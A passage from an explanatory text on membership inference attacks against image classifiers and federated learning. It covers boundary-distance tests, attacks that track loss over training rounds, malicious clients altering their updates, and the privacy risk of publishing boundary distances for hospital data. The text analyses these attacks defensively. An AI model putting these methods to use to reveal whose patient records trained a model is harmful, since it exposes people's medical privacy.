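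The guess fails mainly because the distances of members and non-members overlap. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, gave the attacker the model's parameters and the membership of up to 80% of the samples. They still found that most members and non-members were similar in boundary distance and in other measures of the network's response. The clear difference was between correctly and wrongly classified samples. They also reproduced an earlier attack on CIFAR-100 that did not use boundary distance, and it wrongly flagged 39% to 65% of non-members as members.

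When members are rare, most flagged samples can be non-members even if the false-alarm rate is low. On CIFAR-10, the relative test flags 4.0% of members and 1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, four out of five flagged samples are members. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, about 96% of the flagged samples are non-members.

### What many rounds add

A federated insider can compare successive models, which a user of the finished model cannot do. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that follow a sample's loss or predicted probabilities during training. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluates seven such attacks, including FTA and FedMIA. FTA measures how steeply loss or confidence changes over the rounds. FedMIA uses other clients' updates to estimate what a non-member looks like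 in each round, then combines the evidence from all rounds. According to *Res-MIA* (2026), earlier work on cross-silo federations found that combining signals over rounds can work even under some privacy defences.

A server that sees individual updates can also try to tell which client holds a record. In a federation of hospitals, this could reveal where a patient received treatment. Clients see only the combined update, so they usually need extra knowledge to do the same.

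A malicious client can also alter its update to raise the model's loss on one record, as Bai and colleagues describe. The loss falls again in the following rounds if an honest client trains on that record, and otherwise stays high.

These attacks use loss, confidence or gradients, and none uses boundary distance over rounds. Distance might work too, since training on a sample should move the boundary away from it. But an insider with the parameters has little reason to use it, because computing a loss takes one run of the model, while estimating a distance takes a hundred or more gradient computations. Distance is more useful to someone without the parameters, particularly if a client has already measured and published it.

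### Publishing the distances

A published list of boundary distances helps a defender find fragile samples, but it may also help a reader guess which patients' records were used to train the model. None of these studies tested a published list, so the risk has to be inferred from attacks that query a model.

A reader who has only the list can apply the plain test but not Xu's relative test, which also requires the distances of the shifted copies. For correctly classified images, the plain test identified almost no members with confidence. The risk is greater if the list includes misclassified samples or marks them with a distance of zero. Including them raised Xu's AUROC for the plain test from 0.629 to 0.698 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.784 on CIFAR-100. Publishing distances for the same samples over many rounds could reveal more, because it would give outsiders the kind of history that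 only insiders otherwise have.

The client can limit its measurements to held-out samples, as the earlier procedure recommends. The model was not trained on these samples, so their distances cannot disclose training membership. However, if the list identifies patients, it still reveals that the hospital holds their records. The list also omits the training samples, whose robustness a defender may want to know.

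The client could also keep the list and share only summaries for each class. This protects individuals better when the classes are large, but a rare class may contain only two or three patients, and poisoning can also move rare samples most easily. Differential privacy during training reduces what distances reveal about membership, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only this and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, were effective. In central training, though, the noise tends to bring samples closer to the boundary, so a federation that adds it to make distances safer to publish may make its samples more fragile.
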